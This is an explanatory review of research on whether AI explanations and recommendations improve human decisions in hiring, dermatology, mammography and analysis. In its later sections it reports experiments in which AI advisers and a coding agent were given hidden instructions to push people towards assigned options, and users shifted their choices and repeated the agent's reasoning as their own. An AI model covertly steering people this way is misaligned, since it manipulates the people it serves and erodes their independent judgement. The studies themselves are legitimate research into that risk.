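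*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) argues that an explanation can improve a decision only if it gives the person useful information they would otherwise have missed. It reanalyses two earlier experiments in which people classified texts. In one, people tried to detect deceptive writing, and all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their decisions. In the other, they judged whether a text was positive or negative, and explanations made little difference because they added hardly anything to what people had already taken from the text. An organisation could apply this by observing which mistakes reviewers make without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply what they missed.

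However, the explanations may have improved deception detection simply by making people defer to the AI, if it is much more accurate than they are. People are very bad at this kind of task. *Beyond AI advice* reports that in a similar experiment with hotel reviews, participants working alone were right 51.1 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. The improvement on the logic questions is more convincing because the students ended up more accurate than the AI.

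Whether reasons help people tell right advice from wrong depends a good deal on whether they add information people lack. Photographs of similar mushrooms and reasons for and against each answer give people something to compare with the case in front of them, but GPT-4o's comments on a student's study habits mostly repeated a table that participants had already read.

### Learning from feedback

People may also need practice to learn which reasons to believe. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) examined whether participants in 74 earlier studies got feedback (the correct answer after each case). They compared the person and AI together with whichever did better alone. When people had explanations but no feedback, the combination did worse by 0.31 standard deviations. When they had both, it did better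 by 0.30, although the margin of error for that figure includes zero. Feedback made no clear difference in studies without explanations.

Only ten of the 74 studies gave any feedback, and none of them compared the same task with and without it. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that the studies with feedback may have differed from the others in other ways. In Marusich and colleagues' experiment, rationales did not make participants more accurate, even though they learned the right answer after every case. Twenty cases may have been too few to learn from, or the rationales may have contained no reliable signs of error.

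Feedback would be hard to provide in most screening, because organisations rarely learn how rejected cases would have turned out. Reviewers would therefore get the least practice with rationales for rejection, the only kind that changed decisions in the MIT Solve experiment.

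## What do studies of hiring and medical screening show?

Experiments in hiring and medicine are closer to real screening than puzzles and exam questions, which leave out much of what makes screening hard, such as long documents, professional habits and mistakes that hurt somebody. But in the three hiring experiments below, people saw a verdict alone or with a heat map or bar chart, never with a paragraph of reasons. These experiments show how strongly a verdict influences people, but not how recruiters would respond to the reports that multi-agent hiring systems write.

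### When a hiring AI prefers one race

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people in the United States to act as recruiters. In each scenario, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three applicants to interview. Four applicants were about equally well qualified; two were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The fifth was unqualified, to check whether participants were paying attention. Names and membership of student associations signalled each applicant's race.

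Participants first chose applicants without AI. In three more scenarios, a green tick or red cross beside each applicant showed the AI's recommendation, and the recommendations were balanced, moderately biased or extremely biased. To find a realistic level for the moderate bias, Wilson and colleagues had three language models rank the résumés, and the models ranked White applicants higher for most jobs. Other participants saw the same bias reversed. After exclusions, 1,526 scenarios remained. The table shows how often people chose two White applicants and one other.

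| Whom the AI favoured | Well-paid jobs | Low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 41% |
| Neither group | 49% | 54% |
| White applicants, about three times in four | 75% | 70% |
| White applicants, always | 90% | 85% |
| Non-White applicants, about three times in four | 25% | 23% |
| Non-White applicants, always | 9% | 14% |

With moderate bias, people's choices did not differ significantly from the AI's recommendations. With extreme bias, they held back only slightly.

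The percentages make the change look a little larger than it was, because anyone who picks three of the four qualified applicants must choose more from one group than the other. But the gap between equally qualified people was still very large when the AI always favoured White applicants for well-paid jobs. Each White applicant then had about a 95 per cent chance of an interview and each non-White applicant about 55 per cent, whereas both had about 75 per cent without AI.

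Participants also had little reason to resist the AI's recommendations. Someone who can't choose between two equally good applicants may pick the one the AI ticked, and no single choice like this is a mistake. The harm appears only across many decisions, which is a problem for laws that rely on a person to oversee each one. But the experiment doesn't show that people would choose a clearly weaker applicant because the AI favoured him.

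To look for ways to reduce the AI's influence, Wilson and colleagues had some participants take a test of unconscious associations between race and status before seeing the résumés, and others take it afterwards. Preference for Black and Hispanic applicants for well-paid jobs was about 13 per cent higher among those who took the test first. They suggest that such tests could make people more resilient to biased AI. The evidence is weak, because no individual comparison was significant and the 13 per cent figure is an average that includes scenarios without AI. The test may have changed whom people preferred without making them less likely to follow the AI.

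People who said afterwards that the AI's recommendations had not been important to them were still sometimes swayed by its bias. Their choices changed by an average of only 4 percentage points when an extreme bias matched the usual stereotype (preferring White applicants for well-paid jobs and others for low-paid ones), but by 49 points when the bias went the other way. This exploratory result suggests that people are better at noticing a familiar kind of discrimination than an unfamiliar one.

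Participants were told in the instructions that they might see information about why the AI had made a prediction, but Wilson and colleagues describe showing them only ticks and crosses. A rationale might not have helped, because it would probably have cited the favoured applicant's experience. Participants could have confirmed that experience in the résumé without learning that race had affected the prediction.

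### Does a better AI make recruiters careless?

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua argues that people stop paying attention when an AI seems good enough to trust, so a better AI can lead to worse decisions. To test this, he hired 181 professional recruiters for an hour each to review 44 applications for a software engineering post.

Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey in which real people had taken a maths test, and told the recruiters to judge applicants on mathematical ability alone. The test results are an unusually good benchmark because every decision, including every rejection, can be marked right or wrong.

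Recruiters worked either without AI or with an AI whose accuracy they knew: about 75 per cent, about 85 per cent or more than 99 per cent. They practised on 12 applications, learning after each whether they had been right, and then judged the 32 that counted. The table is calculated from the paper's regression results.

| AI's accuracy | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions | Time per application |
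|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72% | 20 seconds |
| About 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 seconds |
| About 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Over 99% | 85% | 85% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters spent clearly longer on each application when they had the weaker AI, but those with the 85 per cent AI spent about as long as those with no AI. The weaker AI seems to have made people work harder, and there is little sign that the better one made them work less.

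The evidence on accuracy is weaker. The group with the worse AI had a one-point advantage, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.5). The difference is close to significant (p = 0.05 to 0.06) only on a ten-point scale that also counts recruiters' confidence.

Inattention also can't explain why recruiters did worse than the AI that was 85 per cent accurate. A recruiter who accepted all of its recommendations without opening an application would have been right 85 per cent of the time. The recruiters were right only 74 per cent of the time, so they lost far more by rejecting correct recommendations than they gained by rejecting wrong ones.

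The figures for the 75 per cent AI are hard to reconcile. Recruiters would have had to reject about 19 of every 20 wrong recommendations to follow it in only 53 per cent of cases and still be right in 75 per cent. People who were right 72 per cent of the time alone are unlikely to have spotted so many of its errors, so the paper's measure of following the AI may not be simple agreement.

Recruiters who described themselves as experienced in human resources gained 11 percentage points from the near-perfect AI, while the others gained 17. The difference could be due to chance, but it fits Dell'Acqua's view that experienced people are more willing to go against an AI's advice, which helps when the AI is weak and hurts when it is strong.

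### Right and wrong advice about résumés

Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, gave people explanations of AI advice, though not written ones. They ran five experiments with 1,403 students and human resources (HR) employees, who judged whether each of 16 applicants was suitable to head quality management at a car company. The researchers wrote the résumés so that exactly half met a strict list of criteria. The AI's advice was right about 12 applicants and wrong about four.

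The first two experiments compared advice from an AI with advice from a colleague, and the source made little difference. The other three added explanations. Two used heat maps, which coloured the words the AI had supposedly rated most relevant. The last used bar charts that showed how fully the applicant met each criterion, according to the AI. The table gives the share of correct decisions. Its last two columns cover everyone who received advice, with or without an explanation.

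| Participants | No advice | AI verdict only | AI verdict with explanation | When advice was right | When advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HR employees | 68% | 68% | – | 71% | 56% |
| Students, heat maps, 60 seconds per résumé | 71% | 74% | 74% | 78% | 61% |
| Students, heat maps, no time limit | 73% | 73% | 74% | 77% | 62% |
| Students, bar charts | 72% | 73% | 74% | 77% | 63% |

Wrong advice made people about 10 percentage points less accurate than they were with no advice, while right advice made them 3 to 8 points more accurate. Three-quarters of the recommendations were right, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

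Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over the verdict alone in any of the three experiments, and did not significantly reduce over-reliance. Removing the time limit did not change this, so lack of time was not the main obstacle here, though it may have limited the value of rationales at MIT Solve.

The failure of the bar charts is more surprising, because the criteria were strict and factual. A person could in principle check each bar against the résumé, so Fok and Weld's theory gives some reason to expect a benefit. But a bar doesn't show where in the résumé the evidence is, so the reader has to search two pages for the relevant experience, which is the original task. This fits the argument of Vasconcelos and colleagues that explanations help only if they make checking easier. A rationale that quoted the relevant line might do better, but Cecil and colleagues did not test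 one.

When the advice was wrong, participants who saw a chart were more confident in their decisions than those who saw only the verdict, but they were not significantly more accurate.

### Written reasons about skin images

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) directly tested written reasons on both laypeople and doctors. *Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics (DBMI). The main figures below also appear in DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), which reports on the published version.

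The 623 laypeople each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. An image classifier was right about ten of the photographs and wrong about two. Everyone saw its answer and how confident it was. Some also saw a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation. GPT-4V, a language model that can read images, wrote the explanations, giving reasons for whatever the classifier had decided.

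Laypeople were right 69.7 per cent of the time without AI. The table shows how each kind of help changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

| What laypeople saw | All images | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With written reasons | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

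Forms of help that improved accuracy more when the AI was right also reduced it more when the AI was wrong. Explanations would have this effect if they made people follow the AI more often without helping them tell when it was right. When the AI was wrong, the additional loss of accuracy from written reasons was statistically significant (p = 0.035), but the differences in overall accuracy between the four forms of help were not.

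Written reasons still did best overall, because the AI was right five times out of six. Compared with the answer alone, written reasons added 4.8 points when the AI was right and took away 6.5 points when it was wrong. At those rates, laypeople would do better with written reasons than with the answer alone as long as the AI was right more than about 58 per cent of the time.

That calculation gives all errors equal weight, but they are not equally serious in cancer screening. AI mostly helped people avoid false alarms, raising their accuracy on harmless moles by 11 points. It did little to reduce missed cancers. Since half of the images were melanomas and overall accuracy rose by 6 points, accuracy on melanomas must have risen by only about one point.

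One example shows why the misleading explanations were persuasive. The classifier had mistaken an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a recognised warning sign, and a layperson might well see it in the photograph. But harmless moles can be asymmetric too, so seeing it did not confirm the diagnosis. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4V rarely invented features and more often cited signs that were ambiguous or only partly present.

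Laypeople relied on written reasons even when three dermatologists had rated them as poor. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that laypeople found vague or generic explanations more convincing. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone. More cautious text might therefore have done less harm.

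### How doctors used the same kinds of help

The 153 primary care physicians had a harder task. They looked at photographs of many skin diseases and entered up to three possible diagnoses in a text box that suggested matching names from a list of 445 diseases. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right 11.5 per cent of the time.

The AI's answer alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points, and the answer with written reasons by 17.7 points. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.27), so adding written reasons did not clearly make doctors do worse than the answer alone, but there is no sign that it helped. When the AI was wrong, doctors' accuracy hardly changed, whatever kind of explanation they saw.

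In Zewe's article, Xu suggests that doctors already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their medical training, whereas laypeople use the explanation to form an opinion. This is plausible, but the doctors' stable accuracy is weaker evidence for it than it seems. They were right only about one time in nine, so their accuracy could not fall much. A doctor who replaces one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis is over-relying on the AI, but the accuracy score stays the same.

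Xu and colleagues also gave the task to 320 medical students, who deferred to the AI more than the doctors did. The researchers counted people as deferential if they answered correctly only when the AI was right. A student who rejected the AI's wrong diagnosis but typed a different wrong one would also count as deferential, so the measure partly reflects how much people know about skin disease, as well as how readily they defer to the AI.

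Doctors also did not use much of the AI's correct advice. The AI was right about 80 per cent of the time, but with its help the doctors' first diagnosis was right only about a third of the time. The right diagnosis was among their three diagnoses about 60 per cent of the time, so they must often have listed it second or third. Their caution may have been reasonable, because Xu and colleagues had chosen images that gave the AI this success rate. In testing, its average accuracy on the study's four main diseases was only 48 per cent.

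Written reasons did have one benefit for doctors. They made the doctors' confidence a better guide to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49 between the two, compared with 0.08 without AI. This could help in screening, because a doctor who knows which diagnoses are doubtful can refer those patients to a specialist. But for laypeople, written reasons made confidence a worse guide to accuracy when the AI was wrong.

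The doctors' resistance also seems to depend on when they see the AI's answer. Among those given written reasons, the share who counted as deferential was 19 percentage points higher if they saw the AI's answer before making their own diagnosis. The order made no significant difference to final accuracy in either group.

Specialists may benefit more from explanations than general doctors do. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations that combined written reasons with marked regions of the image. Dermatologists were more confident and trusted the system more than when they saw only an AI's answer, but Xu and colleagues note that the dermatologists' accuracy did not differ significantly. An eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), found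 that accuracy improved.

### Mammography without written reasons

The largest trial of AI in screening involved no written reasons. In Sweden, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) read either by two radiologists, as usual, or with support from AI. Gommers and colleagues reported the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent for the usual method, without raising more false alarms.

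According to the trial's first report, published in *The Lancet Oncology* in 2023, the AI gave every mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. It also marked the suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or more. A radiologist could look at a marked area and decide, without a written explanation, whether it was worrying.

The trial therefore shows that AI can improve screening without written reasons. It doesn't show whether written reasons would have helped further, because no group received them. It also can't show how much the scores and marks contributed to radiologists' judgement, because the AI determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. Mammograms with the highest score went to two radiologists and the rest to one, which cut the reading workload by 44 per cent in the interim results.

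The detection rate is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the cancers that appeared before the next screening was due. The results imply that AI support led radiologists to find about 29 per cent more cancers at screening, but that only 12 per cent fewer appeared between screenings, a reduction that was not statistically significant. Some of the additional cancers may have been slow-growing ones that would have caused trouble much later or never. The trial is strong evidence that radiologists with AI find more cancers, and weaker evidence so far that they miss fewer dangerous ones.

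### Why results from medicine may not apply to hiring

Gommers and colleagues could estimate how many cancers radiologists had missed because many missed cancers eventually cause symptoms. Employers rarely get similar evidence about the applicants they reject. Dell'Acqua had such evidence only because the people behind the applications had already taken a maths test.

A hospital that introduced written reasons could therefore find out whether its doctors were missing more cancers. An employer that did the same might see only that recruiters worked faster and agreed with the AI more often. The employer could learn more by giving a random sample of rejected applicants a short test of the skill the job requires, which would cost much less than hiring them.

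Doctors can also compare an AI's reasons with years of medical training, whereas experience in hiring seems to give people less to compare them with. In the experiments by Cecil and colleagues, HR employees followed wrong advice about as often as students did. Among the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study who worked without AI, those who called themselves experienced were right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for the others. Recruiters may not learn very much from practice without feedback on the candidates they reject. That doctors seem to resist bad rationales is therefore not a good reason to assume that recruiters will.

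Hiring has an advantage over medical screening for checking an AI's reasons, because many job requirements are factual and a résumé is short. If an AI writes that an applicant has never managed a team, a recruiter can look for a management post in the résumé. If the job strictly requires that experience, finding one shows that the AI was wrong. A claim that a mole is uneven is just as easy to check, but it doesn't settle the diagnosis. A claim that an applicant would not fit the company's culture is hard to check. Written reasons should therefore be most likely to help in hiring when they quote the résumé on an explicit requirement, and least likely to help when they predict an applicant's character or potential.

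## Why might a convincing reason stop people from checking, or make them resist?

A recruiter who reads that an applicant has never managed a team can check the résumé for a management post, but she has to decide to do so. At MIT Solve, reviewers had little time to check GPT-4's rationales and still followed them on matters of judgement. Several psychological mechanisms could explain this deference. In two workplaces, though, explanations seem to have led people to reject advice they would have done better to accept.

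### Fluent writing and the feeling of understanding

Well-written text is easy to read, and people may take that ease as a sign that the content is accurate. But a language model writes well whether it is right or wrong, so ease of reading would be a poor guide to its accuracy.

An experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues, published in *PNAS* in September 2026, fits this account. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), 233 people rated four options in everyday decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a fight with a friend, and rated them again after consulting an AI adviser. One adviser was neutral. Two had hidden instructions to promote an inferior option, and they shifted people's preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 points in emotional ones. Even so, 76 to 87 per cent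 of participants called these two advisers helpful.

But the neutral adviser presumably wrote just as fluently, so the comparison can't show that fluency changed people's minds. They may have responded to what the advisers told them about the options. To separate style from content, researchers need texts that make the same case more and less persuasively. Marusich and colleagues came close to this, and their more persuasive rationales did not make people follow GPT-4o more often than the neutral ones did. Ordinary fluency might still matter, since even the neutral texts were fluent.

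Reading a reason may also make people feel that they understand a case and so see no need to inspect it. This could explain why, in the puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, explanations raised students' confidence but not their accuracy. However, the students were also answering each puzzle for the third time, and repetition alone may have made them surer of their answers.

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) examines checking more directly. Twenty professionals thought aloud while using an AI agent to complete a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more to the agent finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's output, and they finished less of the test. Work that looks finished may discourage checking,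 but the participants chose how much to delegate, and those who delegated most may have been the least able to spot an error even if they checked carefully.

### True details that carry no information

A rationale can include true statements that are irrelevant to the decision. In *Fooling Yourself*, Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026) tested how such details affect people's beliefs. Their experiment involved no AI. In a laboratory at the University of Siena, 379 participants estimated how likely each of two possible answers was to be correct, then revised their estimates after each of ten signals. They earned more for more accurate estimates.

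Some participants read a story about a series of thefts with two suspects. Each round's clue had a 45 per cent chance of naming the real thief, a 30 per cent chance of naming the innocent suspect, and a 25 per cent chance of naming neither. Participants knew these figures. A clue that names a suspect therefore multiplies the odds of his guilt by 0.45 ÷ 0.30 = 1.5. A clue that names neither is equally likely whoever is guilty, so it should not change the odds.

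Suppose a participant starts at 50 per cent and sees three clues against the first suspect. Each clue multiplies the odds by 1.5, so the odds are now about 3.4 to 1, or 77 per cent. The next clue names neither suspect, so the estimate should stay at 77 per cent. Many participants instead moved it back to exactly 50, as if they had not seen the earlier clues.

Two other groups faced the same probabilities. One read the same story but saw a message that there was no new information in place of each uninformative clue. The other tried to work out which of two urns a series of coloured balls came from, and the white balls were the uninformative signals.

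| Form of the uninformative signal | How often people changed their estimate | Average change, in percentage points | People who typically reset to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clue in the story | 76.3% | 14.2 | 36.7% |
| White ball | 63.6% | 10.3 | 21.6% |
| "No new information" message in the story | 61.7% | 5.1 | 8.9% |

The two story groups differed only in whether they saw a detail or a message, so the detail must have caused the extra resets. It is less clear that a detail in a story made resets more likely than a white ball did. People changed their estimates more often and by larger amounts in the story, but when Albertazzi and colleagues compared people with similar evidence, the difference in exact resets was not significant.

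Participants may have remembered the earlier evidence but reported only what the latest clue suggested, which for an uninformative clue is 50 per cent. Albertazzi and colleagues found that when the next clue named a suspect, people's estimates were close to those of somebody starting again from 50 per cent, not somebody returning to the earlier estimate. A person who judged each clue separately would give the same answers, so this doesn't settle the question. Either way, the estimate no longer reflected the earlier evidence.

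The rationale for the solar-powered refrigerator might add that the founders met at university and rent an office near a port. A reviewer who has just read good evidence of a working prototype might then become less sure of her opinion without moving towards the AI's verdict. Her uncertainty may make it easier for her to accept that verdict, but the experiment did not test this. Checking the rationale for errors would not remove the problem, because the added details are true. An audit agent like the one built by Ye and colleagues corrects claims that the source does not support, so it would leave these details in.

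### A ready answer instead of "I don't know"

Reviewers who are unsure about a case can sometimes ask a colleague or put it aside for a second reading. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on whether AI advice makes people less willing to admit they are unsure. In these experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their language model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong.

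In the first experiment, people left 36 per cent of the questions unanswered without AI and 6 per cent when they could consult it. In a repeat with prepared AI answers, the figures were 44 and 3 per cent. The table shows a later experiment with 843 people. Some of them gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know".

| | No AI | AI available |
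|---|---|---|
| Said "I don't know", no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
| Said "I don't know", money at stake | 41% | 8% |
| Answered correctly, no money at stake | 28% | 11% |
| Answered correctly, money at stake | 27% | 16% |

With money at stake, people without AI gave wrong answers to about 32 per cent of the six questions and lost an average of 3 cents in total. People with AI gave wrong answers to about 76 per cent and lost an average of 36 cents. They consulted the AI less often than people with nothing to lose, but still used it on an average of about four and a half questions. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people with no money at stake averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

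Marcoccia and colleagues say that people's reliance on the advice can't have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was wrong. But the participants didn't know that. More capable models often answered most of these questions correctly, so it was reasonable to expect an AI to answer correctly, and somebody who expects a right answer has no reason to say "I don't know". The fall in correct answers is better evidence of over-reliance, since some people must have given up answers that they knew or would have guessed.

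The researchers can't tell whether people trusted the AI, felt safer committing to an answer because one was available, or mistook fluency for knowledge. They had told the model to answer briefly, and its short answers were enough to make people stop saying "I don't know". The experiments don't show whether reasons would strengthen or weaken this effect.

Referring a doubtful case to somebody else is the screening equivalent of saying "I don't know". If recommendations make reviewers refer fewer cases, an organisation could lose second opinions on the applications that need them. Comparing the number of referrals before and after introducing the AI might reveal this, whereas the agreement rate would not.

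### Analysts and an agent with a hidden preference

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial published by the AI company Anthropic in October 2026, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested how far experts defer to an AI agent when several answers are defensible. They asked 50 professional analysts to evaluate an advice programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to expand or stop it. The analysts worked with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs computer code.

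They had to make four analytical decisions on the way. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the two options for each.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield relative to operating costs |
| How to compare farms | Change over time in farms that joined and farms that did not | Current levels, adjusted for other differences |
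| Which farms to cover | Farms that had enrolled | All members |
| How to weight them | Every farm equally | By production |

For each decision, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent made the best honest case for that option, and the analysts did not know that its preference had been assigned. Under its hidden instructions, it could not falsify data and had to change its mind if the data were clearly against that option, according to the German site KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

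Across the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time. Half of their choices would have matched an option picked by coin flip, so this figure overstates how often the agent's preference caused the choice. If that preference determined 72 per cent of the decisions and had no effect on the other 28 per cent, half of that 28 per cent would still match by chance, giving 72 + 14 = 86 per cent.

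The coin flip for the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.069). But the agent had already influenced the conclusion through the earlier steps. The four analytical preferences alone correctly predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations to expand or stop, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common recommendation.

When the researchers asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's points, sometimes nearly word for word, and 15 per cent mentioned the agent. Just over half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. An organisation therefore can't rely on a reviewer's written justification as evidence that she judged the case independently. The analysts may still have been aware of the agent's influence, because people asked why they chose a method naturally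 give arguments for it rather than say who suggested it, and the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately.

The trial shows that the agent influenced the analysts, but it can't isolate the effect of the agent's reasons, because each coin flip determined both the option the agent favoured and the reasons it gave. To measure their effect, the researchers would have needed another group whose agent stated the same preferences without giving reasons.

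One alternative explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever figure or proposal comes first. KIberblick reports that in 77 per cent of the decisions the AI agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, and that in 39 per cent the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. A number given without reasons can also anchor experts, and their explanations may not show it. The neuroscience news site The Transmitter describes an experiment in which manipulated listing prices influenced estate agents as much as students, but the estate agents mostly denied this and pointed to the property's features or their professional judgement.

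Anchoring is a weaker explanation for cases where an analyst had already taken a side and the agent then disagreed. Analysts switched sides in 60 per cent of these cases, about 53 percentage points more often than when the agent agreed. The agent's arguments may have persuaded them, but the analysts may also have assumed that a capable agent knew best. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts "were persuaded or went along".

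Following the agent may have been reasonable. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), reports serious flaws in 6 per cent of the analyses done with the agent and 55 per cent of those done without AI, which also took longer (a median of 90 minutes instead of 65). The comparison is weak because the group without AI consisted of 11 people who had chosen not to use it, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026). Still, an analyst who sees an agent work quickly and competently has some grounds for leaving a close call to it. Both options were also defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake, and the trial measured deference rather than over-reliance.

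The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to the subject, and almost a third had two years' experience or less in analysis. People might defer less in their own field. But the researchers also ran the agent without assigned preferences, and it chose the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. If many reviewers used such an agent, it could push nearly all of them in the same direction on close calls, and their agreement would then look like independent confirmation.

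### Explanations that people choose not to read

Reasons can persuade or inform only the people who read them. In most experiments so far, the explanation appeared on the screen automatically, but Chan let people decide whether to see it. Participants acted as loan officers and allocated a real, interest-free loan of $10,000 to one of two unemployed borrowers. An AI had rated one as low risk and the other as high risk. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80 per cent chose to see the AI's ratings, but only about 45 per cent chose to see an explanation when offered one.

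Some participants received a fixed bonus of 50 cents, while others received a dollar only if the borrower repaid the loan. Those paid by repayment were more likely to look at the prediction but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. The gap in avoidance nearly vanished when the explanation contained no demographic information. Chan interprets this as wilful ignorance. Participants who learned that the AI had penalised a borrower for being female or not White were more likely to override it, which could cost them their bonus. Participants could avoid that choice by not looking at the explanation.

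Wilful ignorance accounts for only part of the avoidance, however. About 55 per cent of people declined an explanation, but the payment groups differed by only about 9 points. Others may have been uninterested or not seen how an explanation would help them.

Chan's second experiment supports the last possibility. An AI had rated a loan as high risk, perhaps because the borrower had been out of work for two years. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether this gap was the reason. They then learned that the borrower had spent the two years on a full-time professional certificate. This should have made the explanation more valuable, because a rating based on the gap was probably too harsh. Instead, the amount they offered fell by 25.6 per cent. It rose (by 23.7 per cent) only when the researchers took them through the logic step by step.

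A reviewer often has this kind of private knowledge. She may know that the clinic in the refrigerator trial was an unusually demanding place to test equipment. She would then learn more from the AI's reason than anyone else would, but she may not realise this and may leave it unread. Recruiters who are paid for filling posts quickly could also have an incentive to avoid reasons that might reveal discrimination. An organisation should therefore find out how often reviewers open the AI's reasons before measuring whether those reasons improve decisions.

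### When explanations make people resist

A large fashion company tested two algorithms that recommended how many products to send to each of its stores. The two performed about equally well, but employees could understand how only one of them worked. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) found that when employees felt very uncertain about a decision, they accepted more recommendations from the algorithm they couldn't understand and performed better with it.

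To find out why, the researchers held 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom made the allocation decisions. They concluded that people who could see how the algorithm worked engaged in "overconfident troubleshooting". These employees would reject a recommendation because they thought they had spotted a flaw in the algorithm's logic, which they understood less well than they believed. For example, someone who sees that a formula relies on recent sales might adjust its result for a local holiday without knowing that those sales already reflect the holiday.

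This is the feeling of understanding again, but here it made people reject advice instead of accepting it. Employees with the opaque algorithm had nothing to troubleshoot. They also knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test it, which the researchers think made them more willing to accept its recommendations when they were uncertain. Part of the result may therefore be due to the colleagues' endorsement rather than the algorithm's opacity. The interviews offer a plausible account of what employees were thinking, but they can't separate the effects of endorsement and opacity.

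In the second workplace, the explanation contradicted what people already believed. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment at a public employment service in the European Union. Counsellors had to judge whether each newly unemployed person was at high risk of still being out of work a year later. An algorithm gave them a risk score and a rating of low, medium or high, which they could keep or change. At three job centres, 79 counsellors also saw a list of the six features that had mattered most to the algorithm's assessment. At three others, 77 counsellors saw no explanation. The researchers later checked whether each person had remained unemployed, so they could compare every judgment with what happened.

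The algorithm tended to treat a college education as a sign of higher risk, whereas the counsellors seemed to believe that it lowered the risk. Wan and colleagues inferred this belief from the counsellors who saw no explanations, who often lowered the ratings of college-educated people. In the 5,728 cases that the algorithm had rated as high risk, compared with giving no explanation, explanations that did not mention college education reduced the accuracy of counsellors' final ratings by 3.5 percentage points. Explanations that did mention it reduced accuracy by another 10.4 points, for a total of about 14.

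Most of the additional loss came from ratings that counsellors had changed. Wan and colleagues suggest that the surprising feature drew attention to the disagreement and away from other facts about the person. For cases where the list included college education, or would have, their regression implies that changed ratings were about 16 points less accurate than kept ratings without explanations, and about 27 points less accurate with them. But the paper doesn't report whether explanations made counsellors change ratings more often. Counsellors may have changed just as many ratings but chosen the wrong cases, rather than resisting the algorithm more.

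The design allows other explanations too. The researchers assigned whole job centres to the two conditions, and with only six centres, a local difference in how easily graduates found work could distort the result. The experiment also ran from October 2019 to June 2020, so the pandemic may have affected who found a job, and counsellors might have been right about graduates in a normal year. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that a clash between an explanation and a person's beliefs can improve decisions when the person knows something the algorithm doesn't.

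### What decides between deference and resistance?

How people respond to a reason probably partly depends on what they already believe. The employment counsellors assessed job seekers as part of their work and had a settled view about graduates. Anthropic's analysts were new to farming and faced pairs of options that were both defensible, so any preference they had formed was probably weak. People may accept a reason when they have no firm opinion of their own, but argue with it when they do. The dermatology experiment by Xu and colleagues fits this pattern, since written reasons swayed laypeople more than doctors.

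The form of the explanation may also matter. A list that shows "college education" next to a high risk rating gives no argument, and a counsellor who finds this absurd can't ask about it. The analysts' agent could explain why its option made sense and respond to objections. Wan and colleagues recommend telling counsellors why an unexpected feature might be linked to unemployment, which a written rationale could do. This might reduce the resistance that a bare list provokes, but it would do so equally well whether the link was real or the language model had made it up.

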